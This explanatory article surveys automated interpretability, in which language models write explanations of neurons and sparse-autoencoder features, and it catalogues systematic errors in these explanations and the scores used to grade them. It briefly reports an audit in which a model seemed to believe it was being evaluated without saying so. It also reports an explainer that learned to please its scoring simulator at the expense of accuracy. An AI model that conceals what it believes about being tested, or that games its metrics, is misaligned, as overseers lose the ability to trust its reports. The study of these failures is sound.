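# Auditing large collections of model-written explanations for systematic error

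## How language models come to write millions of explanations

Automated interpretability is the use of language models to describe, in ordinary words, what the internal parts of other language models do. Researchers used to work out each part's role by hand. Since 2023 they have increasingly used models instead, and public databases now contain more descriptions than any team could read. People who audit such a database want to know how many of its descriptions are wrong and whether the wrong ones have something in common. The second question is harder, and answering it starts with understanding how models write the descriptions.

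### Neurons and features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns them into long lists of numbers, passes the lists through a series of layers and converts the result back into text. The numbers between the input and output text are called activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an introduction for general readers, likens them to neural activity in a brain, which is about as hard to interpret.

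The neuron is the obvious part of a model to start with. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) defines a neuron as one of the intermediate dimensions of a layer's feed-forward network. In practice, it is a single number that the layer computes for each token, and the neuron counts as active when that number is positive. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several kinds of text with no evident connection. The usual account is that a model has far more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

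A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to undo this mixing. In the notation of Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, it takes an activation x, a list of n numbers, and computes

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here f is a list of M numbers, much longer than x, and σ is a function that sets most of them to zero. The second line computes x̂, an approximation of x, from the few that are left. Training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀, which is the approximation error plus a penalty of λ for every non-zero entry in f. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the space of activations, called a feature, and the matching entry of f is how strongly that feature is active. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses an SAE that turns 3,584 numbers from Gemma-2-9b, an open model from Google, into 16,384 features. Typically fewer than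 1% of an SAE's features are active at once.

Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page describes a feature as a detector that activates when the model encounters a specific concept, such as cats. Lieberum and colleagues more carefully call the learned directions "latents", to distinguish them from the concepts that the model supposedly holds, and nothing in the training formula guarantees that the two coincide. Most writers say "feature" anyway. Here, "unit" means either a neuron or a feature, since both receive explanations.

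### One feature, from text to database

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the standard pipeline with a real feature. The first step is to run a model and its sparse autoencoder (SAE) over 10 million tokens of web text and record where each feature is active. Some features end up with few or no examples. In an SAE with about 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, 15% never became active on that text, and 30% did so no more than 200 times.

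For each feature with enough material, the pipeline picks 40 activating examples, which are 32-token pieces of text on which the feature is active. It sends them to the explainer, the model that writes explanations, in this case Llama 3.1 70B. The prompt includes the examples with their active tokens marked, the strength of each activation, and an instruction to describe concisely what the examples share. The illustrated feature was active in phrases such as "will contractively return", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". The explainer described it in one sentence, as prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often a return or a reversal. Descriptions are usually shorter than that one. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives 10 to 20 tokens as typical.

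A model called the scorer then grades the explanation by using it to predict where the feature is active. It receives the explanation and a new mix of texts, such as one about needing to go back and another listing frozen pizzas and snacks, and picks the ones on which it predicts the feature is active. The better its picks match the recorded activations, the higher the score. In some versions, the scorer predicts the activation strength at every token instead of giving a yes or no for each text.

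The explanation then goes into a database, most often Neuronpedia, an open-source platform for looking inside models. A typical entry, for a feature in the ninth layer of Llama 3.1 8B, begins 'instances of the word "explain" and its variations'. Neuronpedia lists the explainer as GPT-4o mini and shows that a bot triggered the request, so quite possibly no person was involved. Visitors can search the explanations by meaning. They can also enter their own text to see which features respond. *Announcing Neuronpedia platform for accelerating research* justifies this function on the grounds that a feature's strongest examples can mislead.

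In one variation, *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) has the explainer write many candidates for each neuron and keeps the one with the best score. For example, one neuron in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to word fragments such as "ab" in "stab" and "LAB". The candidate that listed the fragments scored 0.86, while one about mentions of stability and reliability sounded sensible but scored 0.08. A pipeline that generated only one candidate might well have stored the low-scoring one. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) mentions agents that propose, test and revise explanations, and introduces a model that produces a sentence directly from a feature's direction, without needing examples for each feature.

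### Size and cost

The OpenAI paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the explain-and-score method for language models on 9 May 2023. It used GPT-4 to explain neurons in GPT-2 and grade the explanations. OpenAI released explanations for all 307,200 neurons and acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match.

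Prices then fell quickly. In July 2024 EleutherAI, the open-source research group behind the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues, estimated that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. By the 2025 paper, writing the explanations cost $200 per million features. With 100 test texts per feature, Paulo and colleagues estimated that the two cheaper kinds of score that rely on a language model cost $588 and $676 per 100,000 features. Grading a million explanations that way therefore costs roughly thirty times as much as writing them, which gives anyone short of money a reason to grade on fewer texts.

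In October 2024, Choi and colleagues at the research lab Transluce published descriptions of all 458,752 neurons in the feed-forward layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They paid about $0.046 per neuron, or some $21,000 in all. Neurons in this model can take strongly positive or strongly negative values, and the team described both. For example, one neuron is strongly positive on phrases like "east coast" and strongly negative on places in the Pacific Northwest. The descriptions averaged 0.61 on the team's automatic score, against 0.55 for a human expert's, although only the model's descriptions had been picked for their high scores.

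SAEs multiplied the number of things to explain. Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind released in August 2024, contains more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features, many of which probably overlap. Its successor, released in December 2025, covers every size of the Gemma 3 family. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) puts the data stored in producing it at about 110 petabytes. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* lists SAEs for every layer of ten models, some with as many as a million features. It also notes that the team no longer treats basic research on SAEs as a priority, so the supply of new SAEs from Google DeepMind may slow. Neuronpedia offers search over 50 million features and other vectors, though they may not all have explanations. It holds more than five terabytes of activations, explanations and metadata. According to *SAEExplainer* (2026), the bottleneck is now explaining features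 well rather than finding them.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) introduced a newer source of explanations, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). In an NLA, one model turns an activation into a passage of text, and a second model rebuilds the activation from that text. Anthropic used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model seemed to believe it was being evaluated but did not mention this in its output.

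### What people do with the collections

The most common use of these explanations is search. A researcher who wants to know whether a model represents fraudulent emails, for example, types in that phrase and gets a list of units whose explanations closely match it. *Gemma Scope 2* describes a feature for fraudulent emails that is active on phrases like "Nigerian Prince" and "spot a scam".

Search often leads to steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening chosen units while it runs. Choi and colleagues built an interface that lets the user find neurons by their descriptions, group similar ones and edit each group together, for example every neuron tied to a misleading cue that the model has picked up.

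Safety audits depend on the same lookups, with more at stake. Google DeepMind hopes that researchers will use its tools to audit and debug AI agents, and Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) demo centres on safety-relevant features in the largest Gemma 3 model. Kim and colleagues designed their system for experts who check features before such analyses. An auditor who searches the explanations for deception and finds nothing can conclude that the model has no unit for it only if the explanation of any such unit would mention deception.

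### Scattered and systematic error

If 100,000 of a million explanations are wrong and the mistakes fall at random, each topic loses about a tenth of its units on average. A search on a topic with 500 units turns up around 450, and few users would notice the difference. Even a topic with only five units is unlikely to disappear from search results, because the chance that all five have wrong explanations is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000.

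Now suppose that the same 100,000 mistakes all fall on one kind of unit. Kim and colleagues give the example of a feature active on "freind", "adress" and "recieve", which is clearly about misspelling. An explainer that tends to look for topics might describe it as informal personal writing. If the explainer makes that mistake with every spelling feature in the collection, a search for misspellings will find nothing, however many such features exist, and the user will reasonably infer that the model has none. All other searches will work correctly. The collection is 90% accurate in both cases, so users can't tell from the overall accuracy which case they are in.

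A systematic error is a mistake that recurs across many explanations because of a shared cause, so it does not average out. If mistakes are independent and occur at rate p, the chance that k explanations are all wrong is pᵏ. This shrinks fast as k grows, so reading a few more explanations is good protection. When the mistakes share a cause, the fifth explanation is wrong for the same reason as the first, and reading it adds almost nothing.

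Real collections surely contain both random and systematic errors, in unknown proportions. Random errors would make explanations too narrow about as often as too broad, but there are signs that explanations are more often too broad. The contributor notes to the 2023 OpenAI paper credit Leo Gao, one of its authors, with noticing that explanations were too broad. Three years later, *SAEExplainer* still reports widespread over-generalisation, along with made-up explanations.

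### No answer key

Most of these explanations can't be checked against correct ones, because for most units none exist. Nobody designed the features of an SAE; they result from training that rewards reconstructing activations accurately with few active features. The training objective has no term for meaning, so any explanation of a feature is a guess made afterwards.

Researchers can measure exactly where a unit is active, so they can test the predictions that an explanation implies. But many different explanations can fit the same limited evidence. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Explaining it as the word "stop" is too broad, and explaining it as "stop" after "don't" is too narrow. If the activating examples all happen to contain "don't", the narrow explanation fits every one of them, and an explainer given only those examples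 has no evidence that the feature is also active after "won't".

For some units, it is unclear what would count as a correct explanation. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words related to reputation, but no simple pattern in the text activates it. One could explain the feature by what activates it or by its effects, and the two explanations would have little in common. In 2023, OpenAI raised the possibility that some neurons represent concepts that humans don't understand or have no words for, in which case a short correct explanation may not exist.

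Answer keys exist for cases that researchers build themselves. Bills and colleagues made a set of "neuron puzzles", invented neurons with known explanations, and Choi and colleagues later used 19 of them as worked examples in their prompts. Nobody knows how far success on invented neurons carries over to natural ones. Human descriptions are not a definitive answer key either. For a neuron that responds to terms from reinforcement learning, the model's description received an automatic score of 0.83 and the human's received 0.74, though the two read much alike. Kim and colleagues treat such scores as substitutes for a missing answer key. They point out that different scoring methods can rate the same explanation differently, and that different explainers often produce contradictory explanations of the same feature.

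The remaining option is for people to read the explanations. At one minute per feature, a single SAE with 16,384 features would take 273 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, which is feasible. But the 30 million features of Gemma Scope would take 500,000 hours, a year's work for 250 people. A minute is also optimistic, because Kim and colleagues attach 20 activating examples, three explanations and nine scores to each feature, and a careful reader would want to look at most of that. They note that earlier SAE studies typically inspected around a hundred features by hand, which is 0.6% of a 16,384-feature SAE. Only the scorer checked the other explanations, and in most of EleutherAI's 2024 experiments the scorer was the same model that had written them.

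## Where systematic errors in explanations come from

Errors repeat across a collection when one stage of the pipeline handles many units in the same flawed way. The flaw can come from the examples given to the explainer, the wording it tends to use, or the decision to describe only what activates a unit. It can also come from the SAE, which sets the boundaries of every feature before the explainer describes it, or from older explanations used to train new explainers. Each source needs a different fix, so an auditor who finds a wrong explanation will also want to know which stage produced it.

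### Examples from one text collection

Explainers usually work from a unit's strongest activations in a single collection of text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), published two years before OpenAI automated the writing of explanations, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues showed how misleading this can be. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT, an older language model from Google, and looked at the ten sentences that most strongly activated a given neuron. A neuron here is one of the 768 numbers that BERT's final layer uses to summarise a sentence. On questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 seemed to be about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia passages, its top sentences reported dated events, such as an air battle in September 1940. On novels, they described people taking a document from a briefcase or a walkie-talkie from a coat.

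Neuron 221 was not unusual, since neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four collections. Two annotators, who didn't know which sets of sentences were random, both found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets and only 14% of the random ones. But they also both found a pattern in 82% of the sets for random directions in BERT's activation space, so the 80% figure is not good evidence that individual neurons are meaningful. Similar sentences lie close together in that space, and each collection occupies its own region. The most extreme sentences in almost any direction are therefore likely to resemble each other, and the collection determines what they have in common.

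SAE features are active on far fewer texts than BERT's neurons, which may make them less prone to this illusion, but the choice of text collection still matters. Neuronpedia classes a feature as dead if no text in its collection activates it, and in some SAEs for Gemma 2 this applies to as many as 29% of features. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts to activate a sample of these features. The prompts activated 62% of the sampled features in the residual stream (the running total to which each layer of the model adds) and 9.1% of those in the feed-forward layers. Most of the successful prompts consisted of a start-of-text marker and a single token, so they are weak evidence of when the features are active in ordinary writing. They do show that a feature can be classed as dead because the collection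 lacks texts that activate it. Without activating examples, a pipeline writes no explanation for the feature, so it never appears in searches.

Using only the strongest activations also biases explanations. If a feature responds strongly to legal contracts and weakly to promises of any kind, an explainer given only the top examples will describe it as a feature for contracts. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain et al., 2025) instead draws examples from the whole range of activations. It sorts a feature's activations into 20 bins and gives each example in a bin of size n a weight of 1/n^0.9. A bin with a thousand times as many examples as another then has only about twice its total weight, so the many weak activations don't crowd out the few strong ones.

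Even a fair sample can leave out the cause of an activation. A model's computation at one token depends on the tokens before it, and a list of active tokens doesn't show which of those earlier tokens mattered. Golimblevskaia and colleagues report that explainers often respond to such lists with empty explanations like "variety of words on variety of topics". To fix this, they trace which earlier tokens contributed to the activation and hide the rest from the explainer.

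### Descriptions that are too broad or too narrow

An explainer with good examples can still produce an explanation that is too general. *SAEExplainer* discusses a feature that Neuronpedia describes as web development instructions, but which is specific to Dart, a single programming language. Texts written to fit the Neuronpedia description didn't activate it at all. Another feature is described as third-person singular verbs, but is active on the word "Hates" in film titles. The paper uses both examples to promote a competing explainer, so they don't show how common such errors are.

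Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, measured this kind of error in OpenAI's 2023 explanations of GPT-2 neurons. Their observational test treats an explanation E as a set of strings. "Years between 2000 and 2003", for example, stands for "2000", "2001", "2002" and "2003". If a(q) is the neuron's activation on a string q, the explanation is perfect when

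a(q) > 0 if and only if q ∈ E

Let T be the set of tested strings that belong to E and also activate the neuron. Then

precision = |T| / (number of tested strings in E)

recall = |T| / (number of tested strings that activate the neuron)

An explanation that is too broad has low precision, and one that is too narrow has low recall. To measure precision, the team had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each explanation and put them into sentences. To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether each string fit the explanation.

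They tested 300 explanations that had scored at least 0.8 under OpenAI's method, out of about 1,700 by their count (more than OpenAI's own figure). Average precision was 0.64 and average recall 0.50, meaning that about a third of the strings that should have activated a neuron did not, and half of those that did activate it fell outside the explanation. One neuron, supposedly for words related to colour, was inactive on "magenta" but active in a sentence about a woman opening a bakery. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.56 and had a correlation of −0.1 with OpenAI's score. That correlation is weaker evidence against OpenAI's score than it appears, because all 300 explanations came from the top of the range and so their scores varied little.

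Such explanations could get high scores because the texts used to grade them rarely exposed their mistakes. If a neuron is active only on "2000" and its explanation is "years 2000 and 2001", half of the explanation is wrong. OpenAI's method graded each explanation on ten texts, five top activating examples and five random ones. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random texts does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the explanation can get a perfect score.

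Some explanations are too vague to be clearly right or wrong. Over 30% of OpenAI's explanations contain the phrase "related to". "Mentions of pizza and related food items" might cover all Italian food or only pizza ingredients, and "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leaves it unclear whether question marks count. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium than English. That would remove the ambiguity, but English explanations are useful largely because anyone can search and read them.

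These results are now dated because they concern a 2023 explainer and small-model neurons, which are harder to describe than SAE features. The test is less dated because it is designed to expose both kinds of error, rather than relying on random text to reveal them.

### Triggers without effects

A description can be exactly right about what activates a unit and still give no idea of what the unit does. Huang and colleagues examined this with their second, interventional test. Given the prompt "The year after 2023 is", a model should continue with 2024. The researchers run the model on the same prompt with 2000 in place of 2023 and record the neuron's activation z. Then they return to the first prompt, force the neuron to take the value z, and see what the model writes. If the neuron really carries the year, the answer should change to 2001. In general, for a base prompt b and a source prompt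 s, the test requires

output on b with the neuron set to z = output on s

and the score is the percentage of prompt pairs for which this holds.

The team applied the test to groups of neurons with explanations about numbers, verbs, times or locations. In every category except numbers, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 explanations changed the output about as often as neurons chosen at random. The team found neurons with far larger effects by choosing those whose activations most closely tracked the relevant words, and in the first layer the top 20% accounted for 80% of the total effect. But no single neuron was enough to change the answer in any task, so part of the failure comes from explaining neurons one at a time.

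Gur-Arieh and colleagues found a similar gap in SAE features. One feature is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but strengthening it makes the model more likely to produce words about war. Together, these suggest a feature for phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which a description of only its inputs or only its effect on outputs would miss.

They propose two ways of describing the output side. The first takes the feature's direction v and computes

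w = W_U · LayerNorm(v)

where LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step and W_U is the matrix that turns its last activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest and lowest entries of w belong to the tokens that the feature promotes and suppresses most. The second method strengthens the feature while the model reads 32 random prompts and lists the tokens whose scores change most. In both cases, GPT-4o mini then turns the list into a description.

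To compare these with ordinary descriptions, the team used one test for the input side and one for the output side. In the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passed if the first five activated it more on average. In the output test, a judge model saw three sets of text, one written with the feature strengthened and the others with unrelated features strengthened, and had to pick the set that fitted the description. Descriptions based on activating examples usually did better on the input test and worse on the output test, sometimes by wide margins. Combinations of all three methods did better than any single method on both tests, except for one input-side method whose descriptions had already been selected for their scores.

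The researchers also compared input and output descriptions by hand for 100 features whose descriptions had passed both tests. Only 41% of the pairs were similar. In 23%, the output description was a more general version of the input description, and in another 23% the two covered different aspects that made sense together. The remaining 13% had no clear relation. One feature had "references to political events and milestones" on the input side and days, weeks and months on the output side. A pipeline that uses only inputs will leave out the output side for every unit it describes. That may not matter to someone who wants to know what a model detects in a text, but it matters a good deal to someone who plans to steer the model. Output descriptions are also limited, since they can only capture what tokens in the vocabulary can express.

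### Features with arbitrary boundaries

Sometimes the error comes from the feature rather than the explainer. In an SAE for Gemma 2 9B, feature 13143 is active on words that begin with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but not on "state". Feature 13256 is active only on "state". An expert testing Kim and colleagues' review system noticed this when the examples for both features appeared on the same screen. Each description is faithful to its feature's examples, so checking either one alone reveals no error. But anyone who used the first feature to find words beginning with "sta" would miss "state", one of the most common.

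SAEs with more features often divide a concept into smaller ones, a process called feature splitting. Much of this splitting is harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one feature for tokens that start with a capital L and another for tokens that start with a lowercase l, and both are easy to understand. In the harmful kind, which they named absorption, a general feature fails to activate on some tokens that fit it because a more specific feature activates instead. Their main example is a feature that is active on most words starting with S but not on "short", which has its own feature.

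Absorption happens because SAE training penalizes active features. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" by a direction s and the word "short" by a direction d, so that its activation on "short" is x = s + d. An SAE with one feature for s and one for d must use both to rebuild x, which incurs a penalty of 2λ. An SAE whose second feature has the direction s + d can rebuild x equally well with that feature alone, for a penalty of λ. Since "short" always starts with S, s is present whenever d is, so the merged feature is always accurate and training favours it. The same reasoning applies whenever one concept implies another.

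Chanin and colleagues confirmed that this happens in a real model. On "short", the model relied on the specific feature to identify the word's first letter, and this effect disappeared when they removed the "starts with S" direction from the feature. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in SAEs that had more features or allowed fewer to be active at once. They measure absorption as the number of absorbed cases divided by the number of words whose first letter a simple classifier can identify from the activations. This probably underestimates absorption, because it counts a case only when the general feature is completely inactive and one other feature clearly dominates.

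First letters are a convenient test because everyone knows the right answer, and researchers still use them to assess new designs such as *Tree SAE* (2026), which tries to learn hierarchies of features directly. Most concepts have no known right answers to check against. A feature for deception could fail to activate on particular kinds of deception, and readers couldn't tell from its explanation.

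Finding such holes requires comparing features. An SAE with 16,384 features has about 134 million possible pairs, so Kim and colleagues show reviewers only features whose directions are fairly similar. The reviewers found few arbitrary splits, but this filter can miss relevant pairs. In the case of "short", the specific feature had only a small component along "starts with S", but it was about five times as active, which compensated for the small component.

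### Errors in the reference labels

Researchers increasingly train models to write explanations, and for that they need examples of good ones. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, took theirs from Neuronpedia. They gave an explainer the direction v of a feature in Llama-3.1-8B, along with its layer ℓ, and trained it to reproduce the Neuronpedia label E by minimizing

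−log p(E | v, ℓ)

averaged over the training features. This quantity is small when the explainer assigns a high probability to the label, whether or not the label is true. One Neuronpedia label, for example, mentions technical terms about computing for a feature that is active on phrases like "rather than" and "not". The trained explainer described this feature correctly, as phrases of comparison or contrast. The judge model, which compared its answers with Neuronpedia's, gave it zero.

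The team examined 100 answers that scored zero by hand. They attributed 43.5% to poor original labels, about 27% to the explainer, 18% to features that are active too rarely to describe well, and 11% to mistakes by the judge. With 100 cases, the 43.5% figure has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. It also doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases, so the team must have split some cases between categories or counted slightly more or fewer than 100. Poor labels were probably the largest single cause, but the exact proportions are uncertain.

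These figures also don't mean that 43.5% of Neuronpedia's labels are poor, because the sample contains only answers that differed completely from the label, and bad labels are bound to be overrepresented there. The sample also leaves out the more worrying case, in which the explainer has learned the same mistake as the label. The judge then gives the answer a high score because it agrees with the label, so nobody checks either one.

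Whether an explainer learns a mistake depends on whether the mistake has a pattern. If labels are wrong at random, the explainer can't predict the errors from a feature's direction, and training on many features tends to average them out. But if every spelling feature is labeled as informal writing, the explainer can learn that rule as easily as a true one. The results are consistent with random errors averaging out. When a simulator model used the descriptions to predict activations, the trained explainer scored 45.1 out of 100, slightly above the 43.3 for the Neuronpedia labels it was trained on. This result is less reassuring because the team also trained the simulator on Neuronpedia labels, so a pattern common to those labels could have affected both the explainer and the test.

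### Telling a bad description from a bad feature

A single score can't distinguish these causes. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses four scores, each between 0 and 1, with a language model as the evaluator.

Clarity measures whether the description is precise enough to produce activating text. The evaluator writes texts that fit the description, and the researchers compare the feature's activations on these with its activations on random natural texts. If P is the proportion of pairs in which the written text has the higher activation, then

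clarity = |2P − 1|

To measure responsiveness, the evaluator rates whether each natural text expresses the concept clearly, partly or not at all. The researchers drop the texts that partly express it and apply the same formula to the other two groups.

Purity uses the same rated texts but penalizes strong activations on anything other than the concept. It is the average precision

Σ_j (r_j − r_{j−1}) · p_j

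where p_j and r_j are the precision and recall when only texts above the j-th activation threshold count as active.

Faithfulness concerns the output. The researchers multiply the feature's activation by various factors and have the evaluator judge how many of the model's continuations express the concept. If R₀ is the proportion with the feature switched off and R_max the highest proportion at any factor, then

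faithfulness = max(R_max − R₀, 0) / (1 − R₀)

If strengthening a feature raises the proportion from 10% to 40%, for instance, its faithfulness is 0.3/0.9, or about 0.33.

The pattern of scores can show whether the description or the feature is at fault. One feature is active on the expression "under one's belt", but its description is just "belt". Clarity is low because texts about belts rarely activate the feature, while responsiveness and purity are high. The feature is fine, but the description needs rewriting. In another case, the description captures the feature's main concept, but purity is low because the feature also responds to unrelated things. A better explainer would help less here than a better SAE. Low purity doesn't always mean the feature is at fault, though, because purity also depends on the description. A feature with one broad meaning would also get a low purity score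 if its description covered only part of that meaning, and someone would have to read the examples to tell the difference.

Puri and colleagues also used the scores to compare ways of building a pipeline. Each experiment covered 1,000 random features from one layer. The table gives average scores for features from Gemma Scope.

| Change to the pipeline | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
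| Explainer: Llama-3.2-1B → GPT-4o | 0.39 → 0.61 | 0.56 → 0.80 | 0.35 → 0.73 |
| Worked examples in the prompt: 0 → 20 | 0.53 → 0.61 | 0.76 → 0.81 | 0.70 → 0.73 |
| Activating examples per feature: 5 → 50 | 0.56 → 0.60 | 0.77 → 0.79 | 0.67 → 0.71 |
| Active tokens: marked → given with strengths | 0.57 → 0.59 | 0.78 → 0.80 | 0.69 → 0.72 |
| Features in the SAE: 16,000 → 65,000 | 0.57 → 0.46 | 0.78 → 0.71 | 0.69 → 0.66 |

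The choice of explainer made the most difference, though most of the gain came from avoiding very small models. GPT-4o mini reached 0.58 on clarity. More examples helped only a little. Explanations were worse for larger SAEs, perhaps because their features are so specific that they are hard to put into words. Neuronpedia's descriptions scored 0.43 on clarity, compared with 0.57 for the team's, but the team had used FADE to refine its prompts, which gave it an advantage on this test.

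Faithfulness, by contrast, barely changed with the prompts or the number of examples. It was highest for descriptions based on the output tokens that a feature promotes. Those descriptions had the lowest clarity of the four methods compared, which agrees with what Gur-Arieh and colleagues found.

FADE also describes a case in which errors passed from training data to an explainer. Transluce had trained its explainer on descriptions that scored well when a simulator predicted activations from them. Puri and colleagues found that many of the explainer's own descriptions had low purity despite high simulator scores. Among the top 10% by simulator score, clarity and responsiveness were only marginally better than average, and purity was worse. They think the explainer had learned to write descriptions that score well with the simulator at the expense of qualities the simulator doesn't measure.

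FADE's evaluator is also a language model, GPT-4o mini in most of these experiments, and it can have its own biases. Puri and colleagues suggest one that is easily overlooked. A model might name only the concept when describing a feature for a concept in English, but add the name of the language when the concept appears in any other. FADE also scores each feature separately, so it cannot detect the fault in the "sta" pair, whose descriptions are both accurate.

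## Does an automatic score depend on the explanation it judges?

For most explanations in a large collection, an automatic score is the only check anyone makes. People use these scores to filter out bad explanations, choose between explainers and compare SAEs. All of these uses assume that the score depends on the explanation's content. Researchers test this assumption by removing the explanation, swapping it for another or explaining a model that has learned nothing. The score should fall in each case, but sometimes it barely does.

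### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

In simulation, the method from OpenAI's 2023 paper, the scorer receives an explanation and several texts and predicts how active the unit is on every token. If aᵢ is the true activation on token i, pᵢ is the prediction, and ā and p̄ are their averages over all tokens in all the texts, the score is the Pearson correlation

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²]

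Suppose a feature for returning has activations of 0, 0, 4 and 8 on the tokens "we", "then", "turned" and "back", and the scorer predicts 0, 0, 10 and 10. The correlation is then r = 60/√(44 × 100), or about 0.90. A perfect score is 1, and predictions with no linear relation to the activations score 0. Overestimating every activation by the same factor doesn't lower the score.

Paulo and colleagues introduced two methods that need less compute. In detection, the scorer reads a whole text and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in it. In fuzzing, some tokens in each text are marked, and the scorer decides whether they fit the explanation. The marked tokens are active in some texts and arbitrary in others. An explanation that names the right word but not the right context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so it helps to use both.

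The usual score for either method is balanced accuracy:

BA = ½ (share of activating texts accepted + share of non-activating texts rejected)

A typical fuzzing run on Neuronpedia has 20 activating texts and 5 others. A scorer that accepts 16 of the 20 and rejects 4 of the 5 has a balanced accuracy of ½(0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8. A scorer that accepts everything is right 80% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as guessing. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports that SAEBench, a popular benchmark for SAEs, uses plain accuracy over 14 texts, 10 of them random, so a scorer that always answered no would get 0.71.

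### Scoring without the explanation

A program builds these tests, and if it treats activating and non-activating texts differently, the difference can reveal the answers. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked for this problem in 1,001 stored fuzzing runs on Neuronpedia, covering 500 random features from an SAE for GPT-2 small. The model scorers, almost all of them Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B, averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.838, while a rule that only counted the marked tokens in each text reached 0.969.

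Counting works because the program places more marks in non-activating texts than in activating ones, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9. In an activating text, it marks every token on which the feature is at least 30% as active as at its peak in that text. A non-activating text has no active tokens, so the program marks n tokens there, where n is the average number of active tokens in the activating texts, rounded up. That average includes tokens below the 30% threshold, which are not marked in activating texts. For one feature, every non-activating text had two marks and every activating text had one, so counting got all 25 right.

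The rule answers yes unless a text has exactly n marks. Scorers aren't given n, so 0.969 overstates how much the texts alone reveal. Chen also tried a rule that estimates n as the largest number of marks in the run and accepts every text with fewer. It scored 0.905. Because Chen devised this rule after seeing the results, Chen then fixed it before testing it on 500 new features, where it scored 0.902 against 0.844 for the model scorers. On Gemma 2 2B, where only 27 runs were available, the rule given n still scored well above the model scorers, at 0.981 to 0.794, but the rule that estimated n had no clear lead.

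Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them, and these results depend on that reconstruction. The reconstruction is probably right, because Chen ran the scoring code on all 2,030 stored runs in the study and the code reproduced the order of the texts in every one.

There is a simple limit on how well any rule can do from mark counts alone. Let P₊(k) be the share of activating texts with k marks and P₋(k) the share of non-activating texts with k marks. Then

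TV = ½ Σₖ |P₊(k) − P₋(k)|

BA ≤ ½ (1 + TV)

The total variation distance (TV) between the two groups' mark counts is 1 if the groups never have the same number of marks and 0 if their counts have identical distributions. If TV is 1, a rule that uses only the counts can score perfectly without an explanation, and if TV is 0, every such rule gets exactly 0.5 on average. The same limit applies to other by-products of how the texts were made, such as the position of a mark.

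Simulation tests can also give high scores to predictions that ignore the explanation. Neuronpedia cut its stored GPT-2 examples to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so 91.3% of them peak on the ninth token. Predicting activity only on that token gives an average correlation of 0.732. Chen compared this with Jev, a commercial model that chooses between preset answers instead of writing text. Jev scored 0.478 on 49 of these features when given the explanations.

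OpenAI's 2023 tests mix a neuron's strongest texts with random ones, which rewards a scorer for telling the two groups apart even if it can't tell which tokens matter. On 400 of OpenAI's neurons, predicting each text's true average activation for all its tokens would score 0.288, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's real predictions. Nobody has those averages in practice, but OpenAI's files list the five strongest texts first, and predicting activity on those five alone scores 0.227. GPT-4 didn't see that order, so it couldn't have used it. To find out how much of a score comes from picking the right tokens, Chen splits the correlation into two parts:

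r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

Here r_w is the correlation within texts, r_b is the correlation between the texts' averages, and η² and η̂² are the shares of the variance in the true and predicted activations that lie between texts. An explanation that identifies only the right kind of text contributes only to the second term.

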